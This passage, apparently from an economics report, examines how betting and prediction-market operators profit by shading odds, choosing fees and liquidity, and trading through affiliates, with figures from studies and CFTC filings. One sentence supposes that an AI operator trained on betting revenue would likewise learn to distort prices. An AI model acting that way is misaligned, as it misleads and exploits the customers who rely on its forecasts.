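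The profit estimate is less certain than the imbalance because it assumes that a team's popularity does not help predict the result after accounting for whether the team is the favourite and where it is playing. The entrants' actual picks won 50.1% of the time, which would have given a bookmaker a margin of about 4.8%, slightly less than it would have earned by balancing its books. With only a few hundred games, the difference could well be luck, and Levitt found no statistically significant evidence that the entrants' picks predicted results.

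Contest picks are also an imperfect record of betting. Prizes depended on a season's total, which gave entrants a reason to make unpopular picks, and every pick counted equally, however confident the entrant was. The contest fixed its spreads on Tuesday, while sportsbooks could move theirs until the game. Only 100 entrants took part in all 17 weeks. Levitt acknowledges that big bettors outside the sample could have been betting the other way. Paul and Weinbach (2008) objected that betting in a small tournament with a fixed fee might be quite different from betting at a sportsbook that takes bets of every size.

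The imbalance also appeared in real betting. In *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, Paul and Weinbach used the share of dollars bet on each side of NFL games and found significantly more money on large favourites and away favourites. They again rejected balanced books in *Revisiting the Balanced Book Hypothesis* (2021), using data from the 2020 season. Whelan reports in *The Balanced Book Myth* that DraftKings, the second-largest American sportsbook, has begun publishing how its customers' money is split, and that the split is almost never even.

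But unequal betting doesn't prove that the operator is shading. A bookmaker that posted fair spreads and ignored its customers' preferences would also take in more money on favourites. The evidence for shading is that the popular side wins less than half the time. *The Financial Consequences of Unbalanced Betting on NFL Games* (Humphreys) adds some evidence on profit. Its simulations, which used actual betting volumes from 2005 to 2008, showed that unbalanced betting could earn bookmakers more than balanced betting would have.

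### Biased odds from unbiased bettors

Levitt's bookmaker shades its odds because its customers favor one side, but a bookmaker with market power can gain from distorted odds even when its customers are right on average.

The best-known distortion in betting odds is favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per dollar than bets on likely ones. Researchers have often attributed it to bettors enjoying risk or overestimating small chances. Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, show that imperfect competition and ordinary disagreement among bettors are enough to produce it.

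Suppose each ticket pays $1 if its pick wins. The favourite has an 80% chance, but its most optimistic backers believe it has a 90% chance, so they will pay up to 90 cents, 12.5% more than the ticket is worth. The underdog has a 20% chance, but its most optimistic backers believe it has a 30% chance, so they will pay up to 30 cents, 50% more than the ticket is worth. Both groups are wrong by 10 percentage points, but the underdog's backers will accept a much larger markup.

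Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, give the full calculation. Each bettor stakes $1 or nothing. If a ticket costs q and wins with probability π, the bookmaker keeps 1 − π/q of each dollar on average. If beliefs are spread evenly from π − σ to π + σ, the share of bettors who buy is (π + σ − q)/2σ. Ignoring the bookmaker's running costs, the product of these two is greatest when

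q = √[π(π + σ)].

The best price is thus the geometric mean of the true probability and the most optimistic belief. In the example, the favourite's ticket costs 84.9 cents and the underdog's 24.5. Backers of the favourite lose about 6% of their stakes, and backers of the underdog lose 18%.

The two prices add up to about $1.09. A reader who removes the margin in the usual way, by dividing each price by the total, gets 77.6% for the favourite instead of 80%. Subtracting the same number of cents from each price happens to work much better here, giving 80.2%. The odds still contain the information, but a reader has to know how the bookmaker set them to recover it. The relative error is largest for rare events. If the true chance is 2% and the most optimistic bettors believe it is 4%, the usual correction gives about 2.8%.

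Competition removes the bias in this model. Rivals undercut any price that earns more than a normal profit, so every outcome carries the same percentage margin. Dividing each price by the sum of all the prices therefore recovers the true probabilities.

To test this, Hegarty and Whelan compared two betting markets on the same European football matches. High-margin retail bookmakers dominate the first, which takes ordinary bets on a home win, an away win or a draw. The second, Asian handicap betting, gives the weaker team a head start in goals. It attracts professional gamblers, and its main bookmakers compete on price. The 2023 version of the paper covers 84,230 matches. In the retail market, bettors lost 9.4% of the money they staked on bets with about a 26% chance of winning, and 6.1% on bets with about a 48% chance. In the handicap market, the corresponding losses were 3.5% and 4.1%, so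 the bias was absent there.

The two markets differ in their customers as well as their competitiveness, so the comparison doesn't isolate competition. Draws provide a sharper test. Suppose a home win, an away win and a draw are equally likely. Bettors who favour different teams disagree about who will win, but they roughly agree on the chance of a draw. The model therefore predicts that bettors lose about as little on such draws as on strong favourites. A taste for risky bets would not explain that, because a draw at those odds is as risky as a bet on either team. The data fit the prediction, and the 2026 paper confirms it with more than 150,000 matches.

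In both Levitt's model and Hegarty and Whelan's, the incentive comes entirely from betting revenue, so an AI operator trained to maximize that revenue would have the same incentive if it could learn how its customers respond to prices.

### A monopolist that has to learn

So far the operator has known the true probability. If it doesn't, it can use its prices to learn the probability, and profit then gives it a reason to want accurate information.

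In *Adapting to a Market Shock*, Das and Magdon-Ismail study an operator just after news has changed the value of a contract. Traders arrive one at a time, each with a noisy but unbiased estimate of the new value. The operator quotes a bid and an ask, sees whether the trader buys, sells or leaves, and updates its belief. The paper compares a monopolist that plans for long-run profit with market makers that competition limits to zero expected profit on every trade.

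The monopolist starts with a narrower gap between bid and ask than a competitive market maker does if its uncertainty about the value is more than roughly 1.5 times the traders' own. It accepts losses on the early trades because they help it learn the value sooner, and it recovers the money from later traders. A competitive market maker has no reason to accept these losses, since rivals would compete away the later profit. Das and Magdon-Ismail conclude that competition may slow the discovery of the right price.

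Both kinds of market maker narrow the gap between their prices as they learn the value. A competitive market maker's gap would shrink to almost nothing, but a monopolist's settles at a wider level. By the paper's formula, the monopolist ends up quoting prices about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the traders' errors above and below the value, and about 55% of arriving traders leave without trading.

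This monopolist keeps its quotes centred on its own belief, so it doesn't shade them. Othman and Sandholm's operator could profit from moving the midpoint because its traders were wrong on average. Here the traders' errors cancel out, and the monopolist can profit only by charging them for trading. Its good behaviour also depends on future trading, because an operator has little reason to pay for information just before the market closes, when few traders remain from whom it could recover the money.

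Das later worked with Brahma, Chakraborty and others on a version for real prediction markets. *A Bayesian Market Maker* notes that the earlier learning programs became overconfident once they had settled on a value, and reacted slowly if it changed again. The new program also estimates whether the value has jumped. In experiments with people and with trading agents, it adapted quickly and generally didn't lose money, whereas an LMSR usually needs a subsidy. However, it lacks the LMSR's guarantee of bounded loss and runs some risk of losing a great deal.

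### Informed traders, rivals and reputation

In principle, informed traders should stop shading by betting against any wrong price the operator posts until the operator corrects it or runs out of money.

Traders can profit from correcting a distorted forecast only when the error is larger than the operator's margin. A trader who knew that the true chance was 60% could not profit from Othman and Sandholm's quotes of 52 and 62, since she would lose on average whether she sold at 52 or bought at 62. In Hegarty and Whelan's example, both tickets cost more than they are worth. Levitt's bettors have to win 52.4% of their bets to cover a 10% commission, so a bookmaker can move the odds by up to 2.4 points before the neglected side becomes profitable. With a 1% commission, it could move them by only a quarter of a point. A high margin therefore costs customers money and also discourages them from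 correcting a distorted forecast.

American bookmakers seem to have used most of this room. Over Levitt's 21 seasons, someone who bet against every away favourite would have won 53.3% of the time, just above the break-even rate. With about 1,500 such games, that small excess could be due to chance. Levitt also looked for entrants who could reliably beat the bookmaker and found none, though many unsuccessful entrants dropped out, which weakened the test. Where skilled bettors exist, a bookmaker can refuse their bets.

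Informed traders can even make the odds worse for everyone else. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, extends a widely cited explanation of favourite-longshot bias, a model in which some bettors already know the result. A bookmaker loses most to these bettors when they back a longshot at generous odds, so it cuts those odds for everyone.

A rival venue could attract customers with fairer prices, and the handicap market did offer them on the same football matches. *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2025) finds that the handicap odds are the better guide to the true probabilities, and that prices can differ between the two markets even when the same bookmakers quote on the same games. Yet the retail odds kept their bias through the 11 seasons of the 2023 study. The low-margin bookmakers advertise little and hold no licence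 in most European countries, so ordinary bettors must reach them through brokers. Hegarty and Whelan add that some of these firms, such as Pinnacle, sell their probability estimates to retail bookmakers, so a retail bookmaker can post odds that are less accurate than the forecast it bought.

An exchange with an order book offers a more direct remedy. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance doesn't have to accept a dealer's bid of 52 and ask of 62. She can post her own bid at 57, which improves the visible price. This should make exchange odds better forecasts than bookmaker odds, but exchanges have biases of their own. Whelan studied football bets on Betfair, a British exchange, and found that late in matches longshot bets lost heavily, even for the people who had posted the offers. Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* also summarizes work on Kalshi that found a strong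 bias, with heavy losses on low-priced contracts. Neither exchange's operator sets the odds, so some of the bias economists find in bookmakers' odds might remain if the bookmakers stopped shading.

Such comparisons also depend on how the researcher removes the bookmaker's margin. *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) found that the usual method, dividing the inverse odds by their sum, gives biased probabilities, and that the choice of method can reverse a study's conclusions. It also presents evidence against an earlier finding that bookmakers favour better-supported teams. An exchange with a small margin could beat a bookmaker in such a comparison partly because the researcher corrected the bookmaker's odds badly.

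Reputation is probably the weakest of the three limits. If a bookmaker's supposedly even bets really had a 48% chance of winning, an observer would need about 2,500 games, or ten NFL seasons, to distinguish that from bad luck with reasonable confidence. An operator with thousands of similar questions a year would be easier to catch, but somebody would have to collect the results and know which kinds of question to group together.

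A good record of accuracy wouldn't show that an operator was posting its real estimates. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%. One operator knows this but posts 57%, while a less informed rival honestly posts 50%. Under the quadratic score, shading worsens the first operator's average score by 0.0009, while ignorance worsens the rival's by 0.01. The first operator would win the comparison and could advertise the result. Its customers would get the better of the two forecasts, but a worse one than the operator could have given them.

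## Choosing fees and liquidity for revenue

An operator that adopts a cost function can no longer quote any price it likes, but it still sets the function's liquidity parameter b and can add a fee to the cost of each share. The values that earn the most money often differ from those that produce the best forecast.

### The no-trade band

In the earlier LMSR market with b = 100, which opens at 50 cents, a trader who believes that Yes has an 80% chance buys Yes shares until the price reaches 80 cents if there is no fee. If the operator charges 2 cents for every share bought or sold, she stops at 78 cents, because the next share would cost her 80 cents including the fee. Raising the price from 78 to 80 cents would require buying another 12.1 shares, on which she would expect to gain a total of 12 cents before paying 24 cents in fees.

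If the price is already between 78 and 82 cents when she arrives, she does not trade. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) gives a similar example: a trader who believes 50% will buy at 49 cents only if the fee is below 1 cent. The market in that paper publishes slightly randomized prices to protect traders' privacy. Its fee covers what traders could win by betting against the randomness, but a fee creates a no-trade band whatever its purpose.

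A two-point error is small for a likely event but can be large for a rare one. If Yes trades at 1 cent and an informed trader believes the probability is 3%, a two-cent fee leaves her no profit from buying, so the market's forecast stays at a third of hers. The error can also go in either direction. If traders believe the probability is 80%, a rising price stops at 78 cents and a falling one at 82, so a reader cannot correct for the fee by adding a constant.

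A flat charge per trade instead deters small corrections, because their profit would not cover it. A trader who does trade still has no reason to stop short of her belief. At b = 100, a $1 charge deters anyone whose belief is within about 7 points of a 50-cent price. At b = 10, it deters anyone within about 22 points, because the same correction earns a tenth as much.

In the 80% example, the 2-cent fee brings in $2.53 and reduces the operator's average loss from $19.27 to $16.62. No fee could turn that loss into a profit, because the trader would stop trading first. But if a sponsor covered the market maker's losses and the operator kept the fees, the operator would collect the most by charging about 14.5 cents a share, and the trader would stop buying when the price reached 65.5 cents.

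Fees produce a profit when traders disagree with one another. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that a handful of traders can extract a market maker's entire bounded loss. Later traders must in some sense disagree about the price, and their fees are profit. Suppose some traders put the probability at 38% or less, others put it at 62% or more, and they push the price back and forth between 40 and 60 cents. Each swing requires trading 81 shares and yields $1.62 in fees, so 43 swings would cover the maximum loss of $69.31, even if the forecast were no better at the end than at the start.

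### Liquidity as a reward for research

Now suppose the trader must pay for her information. Everyone, including her, puts the chance of an event at 50%, and research would change her estimate to either 80% or 20%. By the earlier relative-entropy formula, she expects to earn 0.193b from either finding, which is $19.27 at b = 100 and $1.93 at b = 10. If the research costs $10, she pays for it only in the market with b = 100.

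The $10 research becomes worthwhile at about b = 52, where the operator's average loss is also about $10. At b = 100, the operator loses almost twice the cost of the research on average. At b = 10, nobody has a reason to trade, so the operator loses nothing and the forecast stays at 50%. An operator judged only on the market's accounts would prefer any b below 52.

Fees can also stop research abruptly. With b = 100 and a fee of 8 cents a share, the trader still expects $10.02 after fees, so she does the research and moves the price to 72 or 28 cents. With a fee of 9 cents, she expects only $9.10, so she doesn't do the research and the price stays at 50 cents. An operator that raised its fee slowly while watching the effect on accuracy might see little harm until the research stopped.

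An operator that charges per share sometimes wants a large b. For a given series of price movements, the number of shares traded, the fees and the market maker's loss are all proportional to b. If the operator expects to make money at b = 10, it expects to make ten times as much at b = 100, provided traders have enough money to move the price as far. It would therefore give a large b to a football match that fans argue about and a small b to a question that only a few specialists can answer, even though the specialists' question may need the larger reward.

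Too much liquidity can also make a forecast worse. A trader with $50 can raise the price from 50 to about 70 cents at b = 100, but only to about 52 cents at b = 1,000. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, Li and Vaughan describe this as the main drawback of fixing b before knowing how active the market will be. If b is too small, prices fluctuate too much, and if it is too large, traders cannot afford to correct them. Li and Vaughan report that practitioners regard choosing b as "a black art".

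*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, 2017) separates the error in a market's price into three parts. Sampling error comes from traders' noisy information and vanishes as the number of traders grows. Market-maker bias comes from the cost function, and convergence error arises because prices may still be moving when someone reads them. Choosing the liquidity parameter b means trading off market-maker bias against convergence error, so even an operator that cared only about accuracy would have no obviously correct value to choose.

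### Market makers that can earn a profit

Several designs let liquidity grow with trading and can also earn the operator money, while keeping a limit on its loss. The simplest, which Othman, Pennock and others published in 2010, replaces the fixed b in the LMSR with a multiple of the number of shares sold:

b = α(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Suppose α is 0.05 and traders have bought 1,000 shares each of Yes and No. Then b is 100, and each share costs 53.5 cents. The traders have paid $1,069 in total and will collect $1,000, so the operator makes $69 whichever outcome occurs. If they had bought 1,100 Yes shares and 900 No shares, the operator would make only $12.69 if Yes occurred. The guaranteed profit is greatest when traders have bought equal numbers of Yes and No shares.

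Because the prices add up to more than a dollar, the operator has to forbid selling to rule out risk-free profits. A trader who wants to bet against Yes buys No. When each costs 53.5 cents, a trader who puts the probability of Yes between 46.5% and 53.5% expects no profit from buying either, so this design has a no-trade band even without an explicit fee.

Li and Vaughan analyse a broad family of such buy-only markets. They keep the general formula for cost functions but choose the price list from a curved set of lists whose prices can add up to more than a dollar. The penalty R in that formula affects prices most when few shares have been sold, and the curve affects them most when many have. They prove that no market in the family can both increase its liquidity with trading and let traders move the prices to match any belief. They therefore measure the information lost, for example by how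 much the sum of the prices exceeds a dollar. With two outcomes, this excess equals the width of the no-trade band.

Their main result on profit concerns the profit rate, which is the operator's smallest possible profit as a share of the money it has collected. Once enough shares have been sold,

profit rate ≥ d² / (d² + 16r).

Here d is the distance between the closing prices and the nearest list that prices one outcome at a dollar and the rest at zero. It depends on the traders and is small when they agree on the winner. The operator chooses the radius r, and a smaller r means a more sharply curved set of prices.

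Li and Vaughan work through the case of two outcomes and a circular curve, with d at least 0.1. The second and fourth columns below come from their formulas. The third column gives the profit rate when heavy trading is split evenly between the outcomes.

| Radius r | Widest no-trade band | Profit rate with evenly split trading | Guaranteed profit rate at d = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.4 points | 29% | 0.06% |
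| 3 | 12.0 points | 10.7% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 3.5 points | 3.4% | 0.006% |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

The guarantee is weak because, at r = 1, the actual profit rate is about eight times the bound, both at d = 0.1 and when trading is evenly split. But the direction of the trade-off is clear, since the profit and the band both shrink to zero as r grows.

An operator can also vary the band's width with the price. Li and Vaughan give the example of a very cautious investor who cares whether the chance of failure is 1% or 5%, but would stay out at either 20% or 80%. They propose a band that is narrow near certainty and wide in the middle. This design profits mainly from evenly divided markets, so the investor and the operator would both accept it. A reader who needed to distinguish 45% from 55% would be worse off.

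The band need not be permanent. *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings* (Othman and Sandholm, 2012) describes a market maker that adds a charge to each trade and puts the proceeds into the fund that supports the market's liquidity. The charge shrinks as trading grows. The market maker can lose no more than its starting fund, and the gap between its buying and selling prices eventually shrinks to almost nothing. In the paper's main example, the charges collected after v shares total α ln(v + 1). If α is 0.05, the first share carries a charge of about 3.5 cents, but a million shares bring in only 69 cents altogether. The method also allows totals that grow faster, such as 0.1[√(v + 1) − 1], which is about 4 cents after the first share and about $100 after a million. An operator seeking revenue would presumably choose a faster-growing total, or keep a band that never closed.

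In *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues unify these designs by letting the cost depend on both the volume of trading, v, and the shares outstanding. For the LMSR, their own design raises b as v grows and adds a volume charge, g(v), to pay for the increase. Raising b from 100 to 200 in a two-outcome market adds $69.31 to the market maker's maximum loss, so the charge must bring in at least that much over the same period. If b is the square root of v, the increase takes 30,000 shares of trading and costs traders about 0.23 cents a share.

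They also prove that no market with at least two securities can have all of the following properties if its prices depend only on past trades:

- Its loss is bounded.
- It offers no risk-free profit.
- Buying a bundle never makes that bundle cheaper.
- Its liquidity grows without limit as trading grows.
- The gap between its buying and selling prices shrinks to nothing.

The buy-only markets keep a gap. In the designs whose gap disappears, the price of a bundle sometimes falls while traders are buying it. An ordinary LMSR has every property except growing liquidity.

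An operator can profit from a volume-parameterized market by setting g(v) higher than the loss bound requires. Abernethy and colleagues suggest tying the extra profit to disagreement, so that the market maker earns money when trades go in both directions and pays for information when they all go in one. They warn against guaranteeing a profit, because traders who are certain to lose will stay away. This limits how much an operator can take from rational traders, though people who bet for fun may tolerate much more.

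### Learning how much liquidity to offer

All these designs fix a rule in advance for how liquidity grows. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a program that learns during trading how much liquidity to provide. The program starts with several candidate cost functions, such as an LMSR with a low b and one with a high b. Its prices are a weighted average of the candidates' prices, and it updates the weights after each trade.

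The program makes these changes to keep a weighted sum of slippage and liability low. Slippage is the extra amount a trader pays because her own order moves the price, and the program compares each candidate's slippage with the average. Liability is the most a candidate would lose if trading stopped at that point. Higher liquidity reduces slippage but increases liability.

Nueve and colleagues prove that the combined market's loss is bounded. The bound exceeds the largest bound among the M candidates by at most (ln M)/β, where β controls how the program mixes them. Traders cannot make a risk-free profit, because the market charges a fee when a change in the weights would otherwise create one. If the candidates are all scaled versions of one cost function, traders can still move the price to match any belief. However, the fee can make very small trades unprofitable, so a no-trade band may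 reappear around the price.

Nueve and colleagues also compare the program with the best sequence of candidates in hindsight, allowing a limited number of switches. Under certain conditions, including that one candidate clearly dominates the mixture after an initial period, the total shortfall over T trades grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average shortfall per trade goes to zero. But the shortfall is measured in slippage and liability, neither of which depends on whether the forecast was right. They leave the link to information aggregation for future work.

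In the simulation, when traders kept buying in one direction, liability rose and the program quickly cut liquidity. When small trades went back and forth, it raised liquidity. Informed traders correcting a wrong price also buy steadily in one direction, so the program could reduce the reward for information just as the information arrives. It cannot distinguish these traders from a crowd of enthusiastic fans. An operator could presumably train a similar program on fee revenue instead, but that signal would not favour accuracy either.

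### Does more liquidity improve forecasts?

The research example suggests that liquidity helps accuracy by rewarding people who find information. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) tested this relationship on TradeSports, an online exchange that ran an order book and did not trade on its own account. A program recorded prices and offers about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. The data contain 247,613 observations of 46,670 contracts on sports and financial events that lasted a day or less. Tetlock measured liquidity by the gap between the best bid and offer, the number of contracts on offer near the current price, and the volume traded.

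More liquid contracts were no better calibrated. Tetlock measured favourite-longshot bias as the average return on contracts priced at 40 or more out of 100, minus the return on cheaper ones. For sports contracts, the bias was 3.7 points when the gap between bid and offer was at most 1 point, and 2.9 points when it was more than 5. For financial contracts, it was 6.1 and 3.6 points. These estimates are imprecise, and contracts with intermediate gaps had smaller biases, so the results don't show that liquidity causes bias, but they also give no sign that liquidity removes it.

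Tetlock also examined how close prices were to 0 or 100, where a calibrated price is most informative. Traders may withdraw their offers when they expect news, which would make illiquid markets look informative even if illiquidity did not help. To avoid this problem, he used changes in liquidity that coincided with activity in unrelated markets on the same exchange. For instance, heavy sports trading tended to reduce liquidity in financial contracts. Greater liquidity led to significantly less informative prices in four of six such tests and had no significant effect in the other two. For example, a financial contract priced at 75 with a 2-point gap would be priced at about 83 if the gap were 4 points.

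He attributes this to some people leaving offers standing after news has made them outdated. Informed traders have to accept all those offers before the price can move. In bursts of trading during an event, people who accepted standing offers earned an average of 1.1 points per sports contract and 1.4 per financial contract, at the expense of those who had posted them. Before events began, people who posted offers generally did better.

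This result weakens the claim that an operator can improve its forecasts just by adding liquidity. A large b can similarly slow an LMSR's price adjustment, because informed traders need more money to move the price. But the TradeSports contracts are a poor test of whether liquidity funds research. Much of the news about a ball game or a stock index is available to anyone watching, so a larger reward may have produced little extra information. Tetlock also excluded the thinnest markets, including any with fewer than 10 contracts traded, where a lack of reward would probably matter most. He studied liquidity rather than fees, and TradeSports charged at most 0.8 points to buy and later sell or settle a contract, too little to explain a bias of several points.

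### Fixing the parameters in advance

An operator that can change b during trading has a reason to cut it once traders have paid for their research. Suppose the trader in the earlier example spends $10 on research because b is 100, and the operator then lowers b to 30. She can now earn only $5.78 on average, but she still trades, because she can't get the $10 back. The operator gets the information for less than it cost her. Next time she will expect this and won't do the research.

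A promise to keep b fixed until the market closes would solve this problem, but the operator would have to choose b without knowing what the research costs. At b = 100, the operator pays $19.27 on average for information that a trader might have found for $5. If the research costs $25, the operator gets no information, because covering that cost would take a b of about 130. Setting b to 130 for every question would cover both cases but raise the maximum loss per question from $69.31 to about $90.

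The operator could instead commit in advance to a formula that raises b with trading volume. b would then rise if the market turned out to be busy, but volume grows when fans bet against each other as well as when traders do research, and the reward for specialists on a quiet question would stay small. The operator could also let a program adjust b, fixing in advance the settings it can choose from and the rule it learns by, but traders would still have to guess what b would be when they were ready to trade.

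A fee is easier to set in advance, because an operator can publish a schedule before trading opens. Setting it at zero instead of 2 cents removes the no-trade band. This costs the operator an average of $2.65 in the 80% example, and much more in a market where people disagree. Fixing the fee at 2 cents protects traders from a later increase, but prevents the operator from lowering it near the close, when only small corrections may remain.

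## Trading in one's own market

An operator that fixes its cost function, liquidity parameter and fees before a market opens can still move the price by trading. Affiliate trading is trading by a firm or program that has the same owner as the market. In an LMSR market, an affiliate can push the price away from the truth at no cost to the owner, unless an informed outsider pushes it back.

### What it costs to move a price

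Suppose that b = 100, the price of Yes is 60 cents, and the true chance is also 60%. A trader who buys until the price reaches 70 cents gets 44.2 shares for $28.77. She gains $15.42 if Yes occurs and loses the $28.77 if it doesn't, so her average loss is 0.4 × 28.77 − 0.6 × 15.42, or $2.26. In general, a trader who moves the price from p to p′ expects to lose

b[D(π‖p′) − D(π‖p)],

where D is relative entropy and π the true probability. This loss is the LMSR's penalty for moving the price away from the truth. An outsider pays it whether or not anybody corrects the price later.

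She pays the $2.26 to the market maker. If the trader is the operator's affiliate, the money only moves between two accounts with the same owner. The owner loses money when an informed outsider sells until the price is back down to 60 cents. The table gives everyone's average result.

| Trade | Affiliate | Market maker | Outsider | Owner of the first two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliate moves the price from 60 to 70 | −$2.26 | +$2.26 | 0 | 0 |
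| Outsider moves it back to 60 | 0 | −$2.26 | +$2.26 | −$2.26 |
| Both trades | −$2.26 | 0 | +$2.26 | −$2.26 |

The market maker ends where it started, so its maximum loss is still $69.31. But that figure limits what all traders together can win, including the affiliate, so the other traders can win an additional dollar for every dollar the affiliate loses.

If the affiliate keeps pushing the price and outsiders keep correcting it, the owner's average loss passes $69.31 after 31 rounds. In the worst case, where No occurs, each round costs the owner $28.77, so the loss reaches $86.30 after only three rounds. The formula does not limit the combined loss, which can grow until the affiliate runs out of money.

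An operator that pushes prices therefore gains by keeping away traders who would correct them. Suppose a surprising price would bring in an extra dollar of fees. An outsider who stood to gain that dollar wouldn't spend $2.26 to get it. The operator's average cost is $2.26 times the chance that somebody corrects the price, so the push is profitable on average whenever that chance is below 44%. An auctioneer's fake bid is similar because it costs the auctioneer nothing unless it wins.

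The operator can also make it less profitable to correct the price. With a fee of 2 cents a share, an informed trader stops selling at 62 cents and pays 72 cents in fees. The push then costs the owner $1.46 instead of $2.26, and a fifth of the price change remains. With a fee of 10 cents, she wouldn't trade at all. The fee doesn't restrain the affiliate, because the affiliate pays it to its own group. An operator could also delay the push until just before the close, or turn away traders who tend to be right.

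Uninformed followers make pushing the price profitable in itself. If a trader mistakes the move from 60 to 70 cents for news and buys until the price reaches 80, he loses $8.21 on average. An outside bluffer could collect that money only by selling until the price fell back to 60, which would correct the forecast. The operator already has the money, because the follower paid the operator's market maker, and it can leave the price at 80 if it expects no informed traders.

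If the operator expects informed outsiders to trade, free trading gives it a reason to make the price accurate. Suppose the price is 60 cents and the operator learns before anyone else that the true chance is 80%. An informed outsider would earn $9.15 on average by correcting the price. If the affiliate corrects it first, the affiliate wins that money from the market maker, and it stays with their common owner. This resembles Hanson's result that whoever funds a market should open it at their honest forecast. The harm from affiliate trading depends heavily on whether informed outsiders can reach the market, and the operator controls their access. Even when affiliate trading improves the price, outsiders who expect the affiliate to trade first have less reason to do research.

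### Why an outside manipulator can help

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about manipulation by outsiders. It adapts a model by the economist Albert Kyle. Competing dealers see only the total of all orders and set the price at the contract's expected value given that total. Some orders come from uninformed traders, and others from people who have paid for information. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price close to some target. The others don't know the target, but they know how likely each possible target is.

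In this model, the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. If everyone expects it to buy 50 contracts, dealers don't change the price in response to 50 contracts of buying. The unpredictable part of its orders acts like extra uninformed trading, which lets informed traders earn more and so leads more people to do research.

In the simplest version of Kyle's model, which has one informed trader, her average profit is half the standard deviation of the contract's value times the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. If these are 20 cents and 100 contracts, she expects to earn $10. Suppose a manipulator adds unpredictable orders that are independent of the others and have the same standard deviation. The combined standard deviation rises to 141 contracts and her expected profit to $14.14, so research costing $12 becomes profitable. Once she is informed, the added noise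 doesn't make the price less accurate, because she trades proportionally more. With or without the manipulator, observing the price halves the variance of the contract's value.

Several of the assumptions fail when the manipulator runs the market:

- The outside manipulator's losses pay for other people's research. The operator's affiliate loses to the operator's own market maker, and researchers get that money only if they can trade.
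- Nobody in the model sees anyone else's order before placing their own. An operator sees them all, so it can stop pushing while a trader with a good record is active and resume when she leaves.
- Competing dealers set the price and allow for the manipulator's expected bias. An LMSR follows its formula and makes no such allowance, so the correction has to come from traders.
- People who buy information can use it. An operator can cap their trades or refuse them.

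Part of the result may still hold, because it depends more on open access to trading than on the operator's good intentions. If traders know that the operator likes high prices, and anyone may trade as much as they want, they can sell until the price is no longer too high on average.

### Trading arms at the exchanges

Most large prediction markets use an order book, where an affiliate's losses don't automatically return to its owner. Suppose outsiders believe that Yes has a 60% chance and offer 100 contracts at each price from 61 to 70 cents. An affiliate that bought all 1,000 contracts would pay an average of 65.5 cents each and expect to lose $55 to the sellers.

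The protection disappears if the affiliate posted those offers itself. It can withdraw quotes of 59 and 61 and post 69 and 71, which raises the visible price by 10 cents before anybody trades. As in the LMSR, the change costs nothing until somebody sells to the affiliate at 69. How far the derivation applies to an exchange therefore depends on how much of the trading interest comes from the exchange's own affiliate.

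The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026) reports that about eight of the 27 derivatives exchanges the agency has approved have affiliated market makers, and it describes the arrangement as particularly prominent in prediction markets. Elsewhere it reports that six or more exchanges let an affiliate trade for its own account. *CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that Kalshi's owner also owns a market maker, Kalshi Trading. The trading firm Susquehanna makes markets on the exchange Rothera and owns 45% of it.

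Kalshi tells customers on its website that "there is no house" (Davis-Diver, 2026, *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*). The exchange itself does not bet against them, but its affiliate, Kalshi Trading, wins when the people on the other side of its trades lose. Davis-Diver adds that Kalshi recruits outside trading firms and gives them exclusive perks, so a customer's opponent is often a professional even when it isn't an affiliate.

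An exchange can help its affiliate through its control of connection speeds, data access, order priority and fees. It also sees orders that other traders can't. Suppose a trader's research convinces her that a contract is worth 70 cents, and she sends an order for 100 contracts on offer at 60 cents. She expects to earn $10. An affiliate that saw the order coming could buy the contracts first and offer them to her at 68 cents, leaving her $2. If the research cost $5, she wouldn't repeat it, and the next price would be less accurate.

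Exchanges with affiliates generally have rules against this kind of leak, and neither O'Boyle nor Davis-Diver reports that one has occurred. But the exchange has to enforce those rules itself, and the CFTC observes that such an exchange may have to "discipline the source of its own revenue". Even if the exchange behaves perfectly, traders who suspect favouritism may stay away, leaving fewer people to correct its prices.

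The exchanges defend trading in their own markets by arguing that customers in a new market need somebody to trade with. Independent market makers don't want to commit money to a market with few customers, and customers don't come to a market with no prices. The CFTC accepts this argument and thinks it especially strong for prediction markets, which constantly list small, short-lived contracts. Outside firms will sensibly concentrate on the busiest contracts, so the need for somebody to trade with recurs with every new batch, even once the exchange is established.

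An in-house market maker could easily make an obscure contract's price more accurate, provided its quotes are close together and it will trade a reasonable amount. It gives a lone informed trader somebody to trade with, so she can sell when the price is too high and buy when it is too low.

Competitors and campaigners doubt that an exchange needs an in-house market maker. The exchange operator Cboe told the CFTC that exchanges can pay independent firms to quote prices. CME, a large futures exchange, called an affiliate trading for its own account an "inherent and stark conflict", and the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted to ban affiliations altogether. The agency replied that paying outsiders is not a perfect substitute at an unproven exchange or across thousands of thinly traded contracts. That seems plausible, but judging it requires knowing how much of exchanges' liquidity comes from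 affiliates, which the agency also asks them to report.

### The ether trades of September 2026

An exchange can also influence trading on its own market without using affiliates. In September 2026, social media users accused Kalshi of faking much of its volume in ether perpetual futures, which are contracts that track the cryptocurrency's price and have no expiry date. *Kalshi Accused Of Faking Crypto Trading Volume* (Nuwwarah, 2026) reports their central claim that repeated trades of exactly $5,500 made up about half of recent volume in the contract. The accusers suspected wash trading, in which somebody trades with themselves or a partner to make the market look active. Higher volume could have helped persuade investors that Kalshi was worth more.

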